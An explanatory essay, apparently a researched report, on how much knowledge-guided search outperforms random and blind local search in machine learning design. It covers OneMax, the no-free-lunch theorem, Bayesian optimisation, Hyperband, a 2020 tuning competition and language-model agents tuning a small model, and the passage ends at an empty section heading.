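# How much directed design outperforms blind local search in machine learning research

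## What directed and blind search are, and how to measure the difference

In machine learning, programs get their behaviour from data rather than from hand-written rules. Training sets the numerical weights inside a model, but researchers must first make many other decisions, such as how large the model is, how its parts connect, how far the weights move at each step, and what rule turns an error into a correction. Each full set of these decisions is a candidate design. Researchers usually can't tell how good a candidate is without training it and measuring the result, which takes anything from seconds to months. Much of the research is therefore a search, on a limited budget, through far more candidates than anyone could try.

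In blind search, researchers draw candidates at random, or make small random changes to a working design and keep those that help. In directed search, they use what they know to decide what to try. How much directed search gains over blind search matters for AI that improves AI. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) identified the return on reinvesting better thinking in still better AI designs as the key issue, and based part of the case for a high return on the record of natural selection. A more capable AI researcher gets much more out of the same computers if directed search has a large advantage, but if the advantage is small, progress depends mainly on how many experiments the computers can run.

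### The kinds of search

The search space is the set of all candidates a search may try, and a test, or trial, is one measurement of one candidate's score. Random search draws candidates independently from a fixed distribution, so earlier results don't influence later draws, and keeps the best. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) treat random search as a standard yardstick for comparing models, because the distribution of scores from a single draw fully determines how the search behaves.

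Blind local search starts from one candidate, makes a small random change, keeps the change if the score does not fall, and repeats. *Collecting Coupons with Random Initial Stake* (Doerr and Doerr, 2013) describes the simplest version, which starts from a random string of yes-or-no entries and flips one randomly chosen entry at each step. Evolutionary search does the same with a population of candidates, and may also recombine two of them.

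Blind local search makes mutations blindly, so a harmful change is as likely to come up as a helpful one in the same place, but it selects among them using measured scores. Each comparison gives some information about which changes lead to improvement, so later candidates cluster around the good ones found so far. Random search doesn't use scores to choose later candidates, which is why its results can differ enormously from those of local search even though neither method uses an understanding of the problem.

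Directed search uses knowledge or a learned model to choose which candidates to propose or test. The knowledge can come from theory, experience with similar systems, or the search's own earlier results. In the last case, the usual tool is a surrogate model, a statistical model fitted to past trials that predicts how untested candidates will score and takes little compute to run.

### Four places where knowledge can enter

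Knowledge can enter first through the search space, when someone decides which settings may vary and between what limits. That decision can matter more than anything the search does afterwards. In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) tuned small neural networks on image data by random search. With seven hyperparameters (settings that researchers fix before training), eight trials were enough to match or beat an earlier, more laborious search. When they widened the space to include several ways of preprocessing the images, they needed 32 trials to beat it consistently, because many of the added options did harm. With 64 trials or more, however, the wider space gave better results than the narrow one, so a restriction that saves trials early can exclude the best candidates.

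Knowledge can also enter a search through the choice of which candidates to try within a given space. An engineer who sees that training diverges will lower the learning rate, whereas a blind mutation would be as likely to raise it. When a language model writes forty separate solutions to a problem, with no feedback between them, its knowledge enters only through the solutions it proposes. This procedure, called independent sampling, is often the right baseline for more elaborate methods, but it isn't blind search because the model's knowledge shapes each proposal.

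Knowledge can also guide which proposals to test. A searcher might generate a thousand variants at random, rank them with a surrogate model, and train only the ten with the best predicted results. The searcher can also stop tests early. If nine of ten training runs are stopped a tenth of the way through because they are clearly behind, the ten runs together use as much compute as 1.9 full runs instead of ten. The saving depends on early results predicting late ones, and early stopping will discard a design that starts slowly but finishes well.

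Most comparisons give both methods the same search space, so random search also benefits from the knowledge used to design it. These comparisons therefore measure only what knowledge adds after the space is designed.

### Forty yes-or-no choices

Suppose a training recipe consists of 40 yes-or-no choices. Each choice has one right answer regardless of the others, and the score is the number of right answers. Theorists call this problem OneMax. It is far simpler than any real design problem, but it allows exact counts.

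A random draw gets all 40 choices right with probability 1 in 2^40, so random search needs about 1.1 trillion draws on average to find the best setting. At one test per second, that takes roughly 35,000 years. Another method is to measure one starting setting, then flip the choices one at a time, in order, keeping each flip that raises the score and undoing each that lowers it. This gets every choice right after 40 further tests.

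Choosing the flips at random costs somewhat more. When i choices are still wrong, a random flip hits one of them with probability i/40, so the next improvement takes 40/i tests on average. A random start has about 20 wrong answers, and the waiting times add up to

40 × (1/20 + 1/19 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 144.

Doerr and Doerr show that the exact average is about half a test lower, or 143. Fixing the last wrong answer takes 40 tests on average, because 39 of the 40 possible flips would make a correct answer wrong. With blind mutation, the search therefore takes about three and a half times as many tests as the orderly version, but without selection it would take a trillion.

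A searcher who understands how the score works, but knows none of the answers, can do better still. Doerr's 2018 survey, *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, puts the fewest tests any method needs for n choices between about n/log₂n and 2n/log₂n. These limits hold for large n; at n = 40 they come to roughly 8 and 15. The lower limit arises because the answers amount to 40 bits of information, and one score between 0 and 40 supplies at most 5.4 bits. The method that comes near it, which Erdős and Rényi found in the 1960s, tests a batch of random settings and then works out which set of answers fits all the scores. It makes the same random draws as random search and differs only in how it uses the results.

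A designer who knows every answer needs only one test, to confirm the design. Partial knowledge also helps a lot. A designer who has a 90% chance of getting each choice right, and who makes independent attempts without looking at the scores in between, needs about 68 attempts on average to get all 40 right. At 60% per choice, the average is about 750 million attempts, still about 1,500 times fewer than with coin flips.

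### Scrambled scores and the no-free-lunch theorem

Local search did well in this example because settings close to the best one also scored well. If the scores were scrambled, so that a setting with 39 right answers was no more likely to score highly than one with 12, local search would lose its advantage. The clearest example is a problem called Needle, in which the best setting scores 1 and every other setting scores 0, so a failed test reveals only that this particular setting is wrong. Doerr reports that the best possible method is to try settings at random without repeating any, which takes (2^n + 1)/2 tests on average for n choices, or about 550 billion for 40 choices.

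This limit applies to every method that uses only scores. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) concludes from it that no hill-climber or evolutionary algorithm can solve Needle in less than exponential time. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) recounts a 1999 analysis in which a simple mutation-based algorithm needs about 1.58 × 2^n tests, against 2^n for independent random draws. The algorithm does worse than chance because it keeps returning to the neighbourhood of settings it has already tried. The designer who knows the answers still needs only one test, because that knowledge doesn't come from the scores.

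Wolpert and Macready (1997) turned this observation into a general theorem in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Any two search methods that never repeat a test and see only scores perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to the candidates in a search space. A method that beats random search on some problems must therefore lose to it on others, and Wolpert later wrote in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that the wins and losses cancel exactly when their sizes are counted. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready concluded from the result that doing better than random requires exploiting knowledge of the specific problem.

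The usual objection is that nobody wants to solve all possible problems. Most assignments of scores have no pattern, and *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) describes the complaint that such "unnatural" functions would never arise in practice as fundamental. Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition for a tie in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. All methods tie on a set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the scores of any problem in it among the candidates always yields another problem in the set. They find that the classes of problems people care about are unlikely to meet that condition.

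Tuning a neural network almost certainly does not meet the theorem's condition. Lourie and colleagues trained 1,024 randomly drawn configurations in each of three settings: a small language model, a text classifier and an image classifier. Near the best configurations, the average loss (the error that training tries to reduce) behaved like a smooth bowl, and this region contained between 34% and 57% of the configurations drawn. In such a region, a near miss helps show where better configurations lie. The theorem therefore leaves plenty of room for directed search in machine learning, but it does mean that any figure for the advantage applies only to the kind of problem it was measured on.

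### Searching without gradients

Following the gradient is a form of directed search so common in machine learning that it is easy to overlook. A neural network's weights vary continuously, so we can use calculus to compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to all the weights lowers the error fastest. For a network with d weights, the gradient contains d numbers, while a score is a single number. The standard procedure computes the whole gradient with a small multiple of the computation needed for one score.

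Without gradients, an optimiser has to reconstruct this information from scores, for instance by nudging the weights in a random direction and seeing how the error changes. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, calculated how much this slows optimisation on convex problems, which are shaped like a single valley. After k steps on a problem with d parameters, the error of a gradient method working from noisy data is proportional to 1/√k, and the error of the best method that uses pairs of scores is proportional to √d/√k. The score-based method therefore needs d times as many steps to reach the same error.

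*Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* (Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026) shows that cleverer algorithms cannot avoid these extra evaluations on smooth convex problems. Even with exact scores and unlimited computation between tests, a gradient-free optimiser working on d parameters at moderate accuracy needs d times as many evaluations as a gradient method needs steps, up to a constant factor. For a model with a million weights, that is on the order of a million evaluations for each gradient step.

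The factor of d is a worst case over a class of problems, and prior knowledge can reduce it. If the solution is known to lie in a region where the absolute values of the coordinates add up to no more than a fixed total, the bounds of Dorn and colleagues for smooth problems grow only with √d. Also, many design decisions, such as whether to add a layer or which update rule to use, are discrete choices with no gradient, so the searcher's knowledge has to come from somewhere else.

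### How far random search gets

Random search has a simple formula. Let q be the share of draws that count as good enough. One draw misses with probability 1 − q, and n independent draws all miss with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q = 0.05, n = 59 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one of the top 5% of candidates. Because the formula doesn't include the number of hyperparameters, 59 draws give the same chance whether the space has three or three hundred, which explains much of the method's appeal.

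"Top 5%" describes a candidate's rank, however, not how close its score is to the best. If nearly every candidate in a space is bad, the top 5% may be bad too. Drawing at least one candidate from the top fraction q with 95% confidence takes roughly 3/q draws, so the top 1% takes 299 draws and the top 0.1% takes 2,995. Finding the single best setting of the 40 choices at the same confidence takes 3.3 trillion. Random search is therefore hard to beat when good candidates are common, as they are in a search space someone has designed well, but it is hopeless when they are very rare.

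### Three measures of gain

A curve of the best score so far against the number of trials shows how a search method progresses. Comparing two methods' curves at the same budget gives the score gain, which is the difference between their final scores. Comparing them at the same target score gives the budget ratio, which is how many times more trials, compute or tokens (the units of text in which language models are billed) the weaker method needs to reach that score.

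A further measure relates the score gain to what was possible. An oracle is an idealised selector that knows every candidate's result in advance, and so marks the ceiling. The gap closed is the share of the distance between random choice and the oracle that a method covers:

gap closed = (method − random) / (oracle − random).

In the example of the 40 choices, with 100 tests, random search finds a setting with 27.8 right answers on average and blind local search finds one with 38.4, a score gain of 10.6 answers. The oracle gets 40, so local search closes 87% of the gap between random search and the oracle. To reach 38 right answers, local search needs about 84 tests and random search needs about 1.3 billion, a budget ratio of roughly 16 million.

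In *COCO*, which describes a platform for comparing optimisers, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) argue firmly for fixing a target and comparing how quickly methods reach it, because "ten times faster" has a plain meaning, whereas halving an error may be trivial on one problem and nearly impossible on the next. They acknowledge that the choice of target determines how hard the problem is, and that a method that never reaches the target gives only a lower bound on the speed ratio. Measuring the score gain is also useful in practice, because a team with a fixed number of processors wants to know how good its model will be at the end.

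The two measures can leave very different impressions, because repeated random draws soon bring diminishing returns. If scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the best of n draws lies on average this far above the mean:

| Random draws | Standard deviations above the mean | Right answers in the 40-choice example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 25 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 30 |
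| 10,000 | 3.9 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 35 |

Going from 100 random draws to 10,000 takes a hundred times as many evaluations and raises the expected best score by about 1.3 standard deviations. Suppose the accuracy of candidates in a search space has a standard deviation of half a percentage point. A directed method that matches the best of 10,000 random draws with 100 of its own then has a budget ratio of 100 and a score gain of about 0.7 percentage points over 100 random draws. The method can sound revolutionary or marginal, depending on which of these two numbers is reported alone.

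A method's budget ratio also depends on the number of draws. Suppose the directed method's proposals are normally distributed too, with the same spread as random search's but a mean 1.3 standard deviations higher. At 100 draws, its budget ratio is about 100. At 10,000 draws, random search needs nearly six million draws to match it, so the ratio is almost 600, although the score gain is the same.

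Real scores also have a ceiling, which a bell curve lacks. In the bowl-shaped region that Lourie and colleagues describe, ignoring noise between training runs, the share of draws within a distance g of the best possible loss is proportional to g^(γ/2), where γ is the number of effective hyperparameters, meaning those that matter in that region. The remaining distance after n draws therefore shrinks roughly as n^(−2/γ). A hundred times more draws cut that distance to a hundredth with two effective hyperparameters, to a tenth with four, and to only about a third with eight. When few settings matter, random search soon gets so close to the best result that no directed method can show a large score gain, whatever its budget ratio.

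Finally, a count of tests omits the computation needed to decide what to test. Doerr gives the extreme case of finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network. A searcher can test whether each pair of points is connected, which takes about n²/2 tests for n points, and then compute the answer without further tests, but that computation may take exponential time. The omission is harmless when a surrogate model takes seconds to fit and a training run takes days. But if a language model uses many tokens on each proposal and the test takes little computation, a fair budget has to include the tokens.

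## Hyperparameter tuning: grid search, random search and Bayesian optimisation

Hyperparameters are the settings that training does not change. For a small neural network they include the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step), the number of units in each layer, the size of the random starting weights and the strength of the penalty on large weights. Each trial requires a full training run, and its score is the network's error on validation data, which is not used in training. Researchers have compared directed and blind search on this problem many times.

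### Why random search beat the grid

Grid search, the traditional method, takes a few values for each hyperparameter and trains a model with every combination. The number of trials multiplies with each added hyperparameter, so three values for each of seven hyperparameters require 2,187 trials. In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, eight random trials were enough to tune seven hyperparameters, while the grids used for comparison averaged 100 trials per data set.

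A small example shows how so few trials could be enough. Suppose we have nine trials to tune the learning rate and the weight penalty, but only the learning rate affects the results, which are good only when it falls within a band covering a tenth of its range. A three-by-three grid tests only three learning rates, each with three different penalties. If those rates are evenly spaced and the band is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range, the grid hits it one time in three. Nine random trials test nine different learning rates, and the probability that at least one lands in the band is 1 − 0.9^9, or 61%.

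Grid search does better than random search if both hyperparameters matter equally. For example, if the good region is a square covering a tenth of the search area, nine evenly spaced trials hit it 90% of the time, and nine random ones 61%. The case for random search therefore depends on the empirical claim that few hyperparameters matter.

Bergstra and Bengio fitted a statistical model to their trials to measure how strongly accuracy responded to each of seven settings. Between one and four settings mattered on any one data set. The learning rate always did, but the others, such as the weight penalty and the number of units, varied between data sets. A researcher who knew in advance which settings would matter could design a good grid, but that knowledge did not carry over between data sets, and a grid with four values for each of four settings needs 256 trials. In their simulations, evenly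 spread points that avoid lining up in rows, such as the Sobol sequence, did a few percentage points better than random ones. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) recommends Sobol points as the minimum baseline for any more sophisticated method.

Random search did less well against manual tuning. Bergstra and Bengio also used it to tune deep belief networks, an older kind of layered network, with up to 32 hyperparameters. In a 2007 study, they and three colleagues had tuned these networks by hand, with some small grid searches, averaging 41 trials per data set. With 128 trials, random search found a worse network than manual tuning did on three of the eight data sets, an equally good one on four and a better one on one. The human tuners had checked whether each change raised or lowered the error, and had applied their experience from one data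 set to the next.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation automates part of what those tuners did. It starts with a handful of trials, random or evenly spread, and fits a surrogate model to the results, usually a Gaussian process. For every untested configuration x, the Gaussian process gives a predicted loss μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). It assumes that similar configurations give similar results. For two values a and b of one hyperparameter, a common measure of similarity is exp(−((a − b)/l)²), where the length scale l sets how far apart the values can be for the result at one to help predict the result at the other. Fitting the model includes estimating l for each hyperparameter. A short length scale means that the setting matters a great deal, so the search also produces estimates of which settings matter as it runs.

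The next step is to choose what to test. Let f* be the lowest loss found so far. The expected improvement of a configuration is the average amount by which it would beat f*, counting zero when it fails to:

EI(x) = (f* − μ(x)) Φ(z) + σ(x) φ(z), with z = (f* − μ(x)) / σ(x).

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the area under it to the left of z. Suppose the best error so far is 10%. The model predicts an error of 9.8% for configuration A, give or take 0.1 points, and 10.5% for configuration B, give or take 1 point. Both have an expected improvement of 0.20 points. A is a safe small gain, while B will probably be worse than the current best but has a fair chance of being much better. The formula thus puts a value on exploring, which random search does all the time and a cautious local search hardly does.

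The searcher tests the configuration with the highest expected improvement, adds the result to the data, refits the model and repeats until the budget runs out. *BO-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for problems with many settings, traces this method to work by Mockus in 1974.

TuRBO (trust-region Bayesian optimisation) is a later variant that picks its next trials only from a box around the best point so far. The box grows after successes and shrinks after failures, so the method is a local search that uses a surrogate model to choose its steps.

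### Two other ways to learn from past trials

The tree-structured Parzen estimator, or TPE, comes from Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues (2011), in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*. It turns the modelling problem around. A Gaussian process predicts the loss from the configuration, whereas TPE asks what good configurations look like. It sorts past trials by loss and puts the best share γ, perhaps a fifth, in one group and the rest in another. It then estimates how densely each group covers the search space, calling the density of the good group l(x) and that of the rest g(x). Under this model expected improvement is proportional to

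1 / (γ + (1 − γ) g(x)/l(x)),

so the best configuration to test is the one with the highest ratio l(x)/g(x). If learning rates near 0.01 are five times as common among the good trials as among the others, TPE will favour them. "Tree-structured" refers to settings that exist only when another setting has a certain value, such as the width of a third layer in a network that may have only two. The original version models each setting separately, which makes it fast but blind to combinations. On the deep belief networks, where random search was unreliable, Bergstra and colleagues reported significantly better results than anyone had published before.

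CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, is an evolutionary search that learns how to mutate. Each generation draws a population of candidates

x = m + s·y, with y drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and covariance matrix C.

The point m is the centre of the search, s is the step size, and C describes the shape of the cloud of candidates. After testing the candidates, the algorithm moves m to a weighted average of the better half. It stretches C along the directions in which that half lay, lengthens s if successive moves of m point the same way, and shortens s if they cancel out. Only the first generation is entirely blind, because C then records which combined changes have helped, such as raising the learning rate and the batch size together. With d settings, C holds d(d + 1)/2 separate numbers, and learning them takes many trials.

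### Hyperband, and random search with twice the budget

All these methods use knowledge to choose configurations. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) instead chose configurations at random and used early results to decide how long to train each one.

Their method builds on successive halving, and their version keeps the best third of the configurations at each round. One of their examples starts with 81 random configurations and trains each for one epoch (one pass through the data). The best 27 continue to three epochs, the best nine to nine epochs, the best three to 27, and the last one to 81. Counting every round at its full length, this takes 405 epochs, the same as five complete runs. Training all 81 configurations to the end would take 6,561.

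Nobody knows beforehand how early it is safe to drop configurations that start slowly, so Hyperband runs successive halving several times, dropping them earlier in some runs than in others. In the example, the five runs start with 81, 27, 9, 6 and 5 configurations, and the last run trains all five to completion, which is ordinary random search. Together the runs use about five times as much compute as a single run would if the right schedule were known in advance.

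Li and colleagues used Hyperband to tune eight hyperparameters of an image-recognition network on three data sets, with a compute budget equal to 50 complete training runs. It was more than 20 times faster than random search. On a different kind of classifier, whose training time grows with the square of the amount of data, Hyperband was 70 times faster than random search and 30 times faster than Bayesian optimisation. The speed-up fell to a factor of six when there were only three hyperparameters to tune, where random search covers the space well.

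They also included a control that many papers leave out, random search with twice the budget of every other method. On the three image data sets, only Hyperband and a version of Bayesian optimisation with early stopping consistently beat it. Standard Bayesian optimisation did not, so random search often needed no more than about twice its budget to match it.

A larger experiment covered 117 data sets and a search space of 110 hyperparameters, including which of 15 kinds of classifier to use, with one hour per data set. Random search with the doubled budget had the best average rank, though nearly all the differences in test error between random search and the other methods were smaller than half a percentage point. Bayesian optimisation did better on the validation data, but part of its lead disappeared on fresh test data, which suggests it had overfitted the validation set. The conditions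 also put the more sophisticated methods at a disadvantage. On many of the small data sets, models trained in seconds, so early stopping saved little. On the large ones, an hour was enough for only a handful of trials, which gives a surrogate model almost nothing to learn from.

### The 2020 black-box optimisation challenge

By 2020 there was mature free software for Bayesian optimisation, but few people used it. A survey of papers at two leading machine learning conferences found that over 80% tuned their hyperparameters, but only 6% or 7% used a method other than manual tuning, grid search or random search. Turner, Eriksson and colleagues organised a competition to change this, which they describe in *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (2021).

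Each problem consisted of tuning a standard model, such as a random forest or a small neural network, on a real data set. The optimiser received the settings and their ranges, and a score after each trial, but had no access to the data. It proposed eight configurations in each of 16 rounds, 128 trials in all, and had 40 seconds per round to compute them. For three months, teams could practise on public problems and get feedback on 60 hidden ones. The final ranking came from 60 other hidden problems, on which the organisers evaluated each entry once, as submitted, with at least 30 repetitions per problem. Labels like P1 and P2 replaced the names of the settings so that nobody could recognise, for example, the learning rate.

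To average over problems with different units, the organisers rescaled each result. Let b be the median loss of a single random trial on a problem and o the best loss anyone knows of. A run that ends with loss f scores

100 × (1 − (min(f, b) − o) / (b − o)).

A score of 0 is no better than one random guess, and 100 matches the best known result. The final score is the average over all repetitions and problems. The organisers then calculated how many random trials it would take, on average, to reach the same score.

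| Method | Score | Random trials for the same score | Budget ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Noah's Ark Lab (winner) | 93.5 | 15,512 | 121 |
| NVIDIA RAPIDS.AI (second) | 92.9 | 12,089 | 94 |
| JetBrains Research (third) | 92.5 | 10,179 | 80 |
| TuRBO, default settings | 88.9 | 2,756 | 22 |
| Scikit-Optimize (Gaussian process) | 88.1 | 2,114 | 17 |
| Hyperopt (TPE) | 82.4 | 477 | 3.7 |
| Nevergrad (one candidate, mutated) | 80.0 | 288 | 2.3 |
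| pycma (CMA-ES) | 78.7 | 220 | 1.7 |
| Random search | 75.8 | 128 | 1 |

Of the 65 teams, 61 beat random search, and all of the top 20 used a surrogate model. Turner and colleagues summarise the gain as over 100 times for the top submissions, but only the winner passed 100, and the team in tenth place reached 33.

The lower half of the table includes Nevergrad's default method, which mutates a single configuration and is close to pure blind local search. With 128 trials, it matched random search with a little over twice as many. CMA-ES did slightly worse, as expected, since it had only 16 rounds to learn the shape of its sampling distribution. Among the downloadable tools, the equivalent random-search budget ranged from 1.2 to 22 times the tool's own, so the choice of directed method mattered about as much as the decision to use one.

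All the top ten teams combined several methods. NVIDIA's entry was the simplest. It took half of each batch from TuRBO and half from Scikit-Optimize, both unaltered, and its ratio of 94 was more than four times that of either method alone. The combination helped mainly on runs where TuRBO got stuck, which sometimes happened, especially on tree-based models and a simple linear one. It gained nothing on a typical run, since the median score over runs, unlike the mean, was about the same for TuRBO alone (98.9) as for NVIDIA's mixture (98.6).

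### What a ratio of 121 amounts to

The winner scored 17.7 points higher than random search. Random search covered 76% of the distance from a single guess to the best known result, and the winner covered 94%, closing 73% of the gap that random search left.

To express this as accuracy, suppose a model reaches 80% with a typical random configuration and 90% with the best one known. Random search with 128 trials would reach about 87.6%, and the winning method about 89.4%. The gain can be correctly described as 1.8 percentage points or as the more than 15,000 training runs that random search would need to achieve the same accuracy.

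The size of the score gain over random search depends heavily on how hard the problems are. *Solving Black-Box Optimization Challenge via Learning Search Space Partition* (Sazanovich, Nikolskaya and colleagues, 2021) reports that the third-placed method scored 98.9 on the public practice problems, where random search already scored 91.7. That is a gain of 7 points, compared with nearly 17 in the final. The gain can also depend on the choice of measure, as a more recent experiment on a different task shows. *Where World Models Break* (2026) searched for inputs on which a model that predicts its environment goes wrong. With 64 tests, a method using a Gaussian process passed a fixed threshold in 41% of runs and random search in 11%, but their average best scores were close, at 1.547 and 1.512.

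The challenge is strong evidence that a surrogate model uses trials far more efficiently than random search on problems of this size. The teams had not seen the problems beforehand and had strong incentives to do well, and the organisers repeated the runs often enough to rule out luck. But the models were small and quick to train, and entrants could not stop a bad run early. The scores came from validation data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain would remain on fresh data. People had also chosen the ranges, and random search drew from suitable scales, for example spreading its learning rates evenly over powers of ten, so the figure of 121 leaves out whatever human knowledge had already contributed.

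A second ranking suggests how much more knowledge helps. The organisers reran all the entries with the real names of the settings visible, so that an optimiser could start from values that had worked on earlier problems with the same settings. The team AutoML.org rose from 92.6 (after correcting a small bug) to 94.8, and its budget ratio rose from 81 to 219. Teams that ignored the names saw no real change. A language model trained on text about learning rates could supply similar knowledge without any earlier trials.

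### Later tests, and what changes the advantage

In *HPOBench*, Eggensperger, Müller and colleagues (2021) tried to replicate the challenge's conclusion on different problems. On 22 existing benchmarks, four of five directed or evolutionary methods beat random search at the 5% significance level, and three still did after a correction for five comparisons. The best record was 19 wins, three ties and no losses. The method that missed significance, a relative of TPE, had 13 wins and five losses. The challenge winner's optimiser did clearly better than the other methods that train every model fully. Early stopping helped most when time was short. At 1% of the full time budget, it significantly improved random search and two of the three other methods it was tested on, but at the full budget it significantly improved only random search.

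More recent results point the same way but don't give a new figure for the ratio. In *carps*, Benjamins, Graf and colleagues (2025) compared three optimisers on 20 test problems with budgets of 77 to 247 trials. Bayesian optimisation had an average rank of 1.50, CMA-ES 1.82 and random search 2.67, where 1 is best and 3 is worst. CMA-ES looks much stronger here than in the challenge, but eight of the 20 problems were artificial mathematical functions, and ranks don't measure how much better one method was than another. When they compared a wider set of optimisers, many of the differences were not statistically significant.

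Surrogate models lose some of their lead over evolutionary search as the number of trials grows. *When to Use Which?* (2026) tested eight optimisers on configurable software, such as web servers and video encoders, with up to 500 trials. A genetic algorithm, which is a form of evolutionary search, started behind the model-based methods and gradually caught up. On the video encoder x264, it overtook one of them after about 300 trials. Eggensperger and colleagues saw the same pattern on very long runs. This fits the idea that surrogate models help most early in a search.

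The standard objection to Bayesian optimisation used to be that it worked poorly with many hyperparameters. In 2016, Li and colleagues cited evidence that it did about as well as random search in such cases. According to *BO-Arena*, research first concentrated on problems with fewer than 20 hyperparameters, but methods now succeed with more than 1,000, using almost the original algorithm. The main change was to assume longer length scales in larger spaces, where points lie farther apart. If each hyperparameter is scaled to run from 0 to 1, two random points are about 1.8 apart with 20 hyperparameters and about 13 apart with 1,000. If length scales stayed at 1, the similarity formula would give practically zero for every pair of points in the larger space, and the model could not use the result of one trial to predict another.

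*Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) traced many of the earlier failures to a related fault. With badly chosen starting values for the length scales, the gradients used to fit the model vanish, and the model never learns. The paper also found that methods that search locally do better in large spaces. So directed search lost its edge in earlier tests with many settings partly because of how people had set up the model. The edge may still be smaller with 1,000 settings than it was in the challenge.

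Small search spaces and noisy scores reduce the advantage of directed search. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) looked for the best of 32 recipes for ten-minute training runs of a language model, comparing a balanced plan of 16 runs with five batches of 16 random runs. The plan's best result was a loss of 1.09075 bits per byte of text (lower is better), while the random batches' best results averaged 1.09062. Three of the five batches matched or beat the plan. With 16 runs for 32 recipes, a random batch is very unlikely to miss all the good ones. The noise was also about six times the gap between the plan and the random average. Two recipes each won two of the random batches, and each recipe's loss differed by 0.0007 to 0.0008 between its two batches. With that much noise, a single run can't reliably show which of the good recipes is better, so knowing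 more about which one to try helps little.

Running many trials at once favours random search, because its trials don't depend on each other's results. If each training run took an hour, the challenge winner would finish its 16 rounds on eight machines in 16 hours, and random search would need about 1,940 hours on the same machines to do as well. With 15,512 machines, however, random search would finish in one hour, while the winner's method would still need its 16 rounds. The budget ratio compares how many training runs the methods need, not how long they take. Benjamins and colleagues did not test parallel runs, and they point out that some early-stopping methods reach their full performance only when run in parallel.

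## Language-model agents against classical optimisers at tuning a small language model

A language model can propose sensible settings before the first trial because its training data include a lot of writing about training neural networks. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program that made this advantage easy to test.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

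Autoresearch gives a coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run commands, a script for training a small language model. The script is about 630 lines long, according to *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026). The agent edits the script, trains the model for five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), checks the score and keeps the edit only if the score improved. It repeats this process without human supervision.

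The score is the number of bits the trained model needs, on average, to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. According to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), the default model has roughly 50 million weights, and the agent may change its shape, its starting weights, the batch size, the learning-rate schedule and anything else except the data preparation and the evaluation. A run that crashes or doesn't fit in memory counts as a failure.

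Autoresearch accepts changes by the same rule as blind local search, but a language model chooses each change and can take earlier results into account. Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy let it run for two days, in which it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, and that the same 20 changes made a larger model train 11% faster. The improvements included adjustments to regularisation, attention, starting weights and the optimiser's constants, according to the newsletter Latent Space. In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a public project where people compete to speed up training. That round cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, from 1.8 hours to 1.65, partly through new architectural components.

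About 3% of the 700 experiments led to an improvement, but we can't tell whether that rate is good without a comparison. Many of the changes only adjusted numerical values, which an ordinary optimiser could also have done.

### Nine methods on the same task

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared language-model agents with classical optimisers in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*. They chose 14 settings in Karpathy's script, such as the number of layers, the batch sizes and several learning rates, and set a range for each. They gave every method 24 hours of training time on one GPU, enough for 288 full runs, and repeated each search three times with different random seeds. The 24 hours did not include the language models' own computation.

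Four of the nine methods were classical: random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC (a form of Bayesian optimisation that uses a random forest as its surrogate model). Two were versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model as the surrogate. Two were versions of Karpathy's agent, one restricted to the 14 settings and one free to edit the code. The ninth was Centaur, a hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model. The main experiments used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, and some runs used stronger models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

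| Method | Bits per byte | Improvement over the default | Multiple of random search's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | about 0.991 | – | – |
| Agent limited to 14 settings (Qwen) | 0.9904 | 0.0006 | 0.2 |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0037 | 1 |
| Code-editing agent (Qwen) | 0.9814 | 0.0096 | 2.6 |
| Code-editing agent (Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 | 0.0140 | 3.8 |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0142 | 3.8 |
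| Centaur (Qwen) | 0.9763 | 0.0147 | 4.0 |
| Centaur (Opus 4.6) | 0.9739 | 0.0171 | 4.6 |

The multiples are approximate because random search's improvement is so small. TPE's multiple would be 4.3 if the default's true score were 0.9905, and 3.5 if it were 0.9915. The multiples are ratios of score gains, and the budget ratios would probably be much larger.

Even the best method lowered the loss by only 1.7%, because Karpathy's default settings were already good. The search ranges also reflected human knowledge, which helped random search as much as the other methods.

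### Crashes, small steps and lost history

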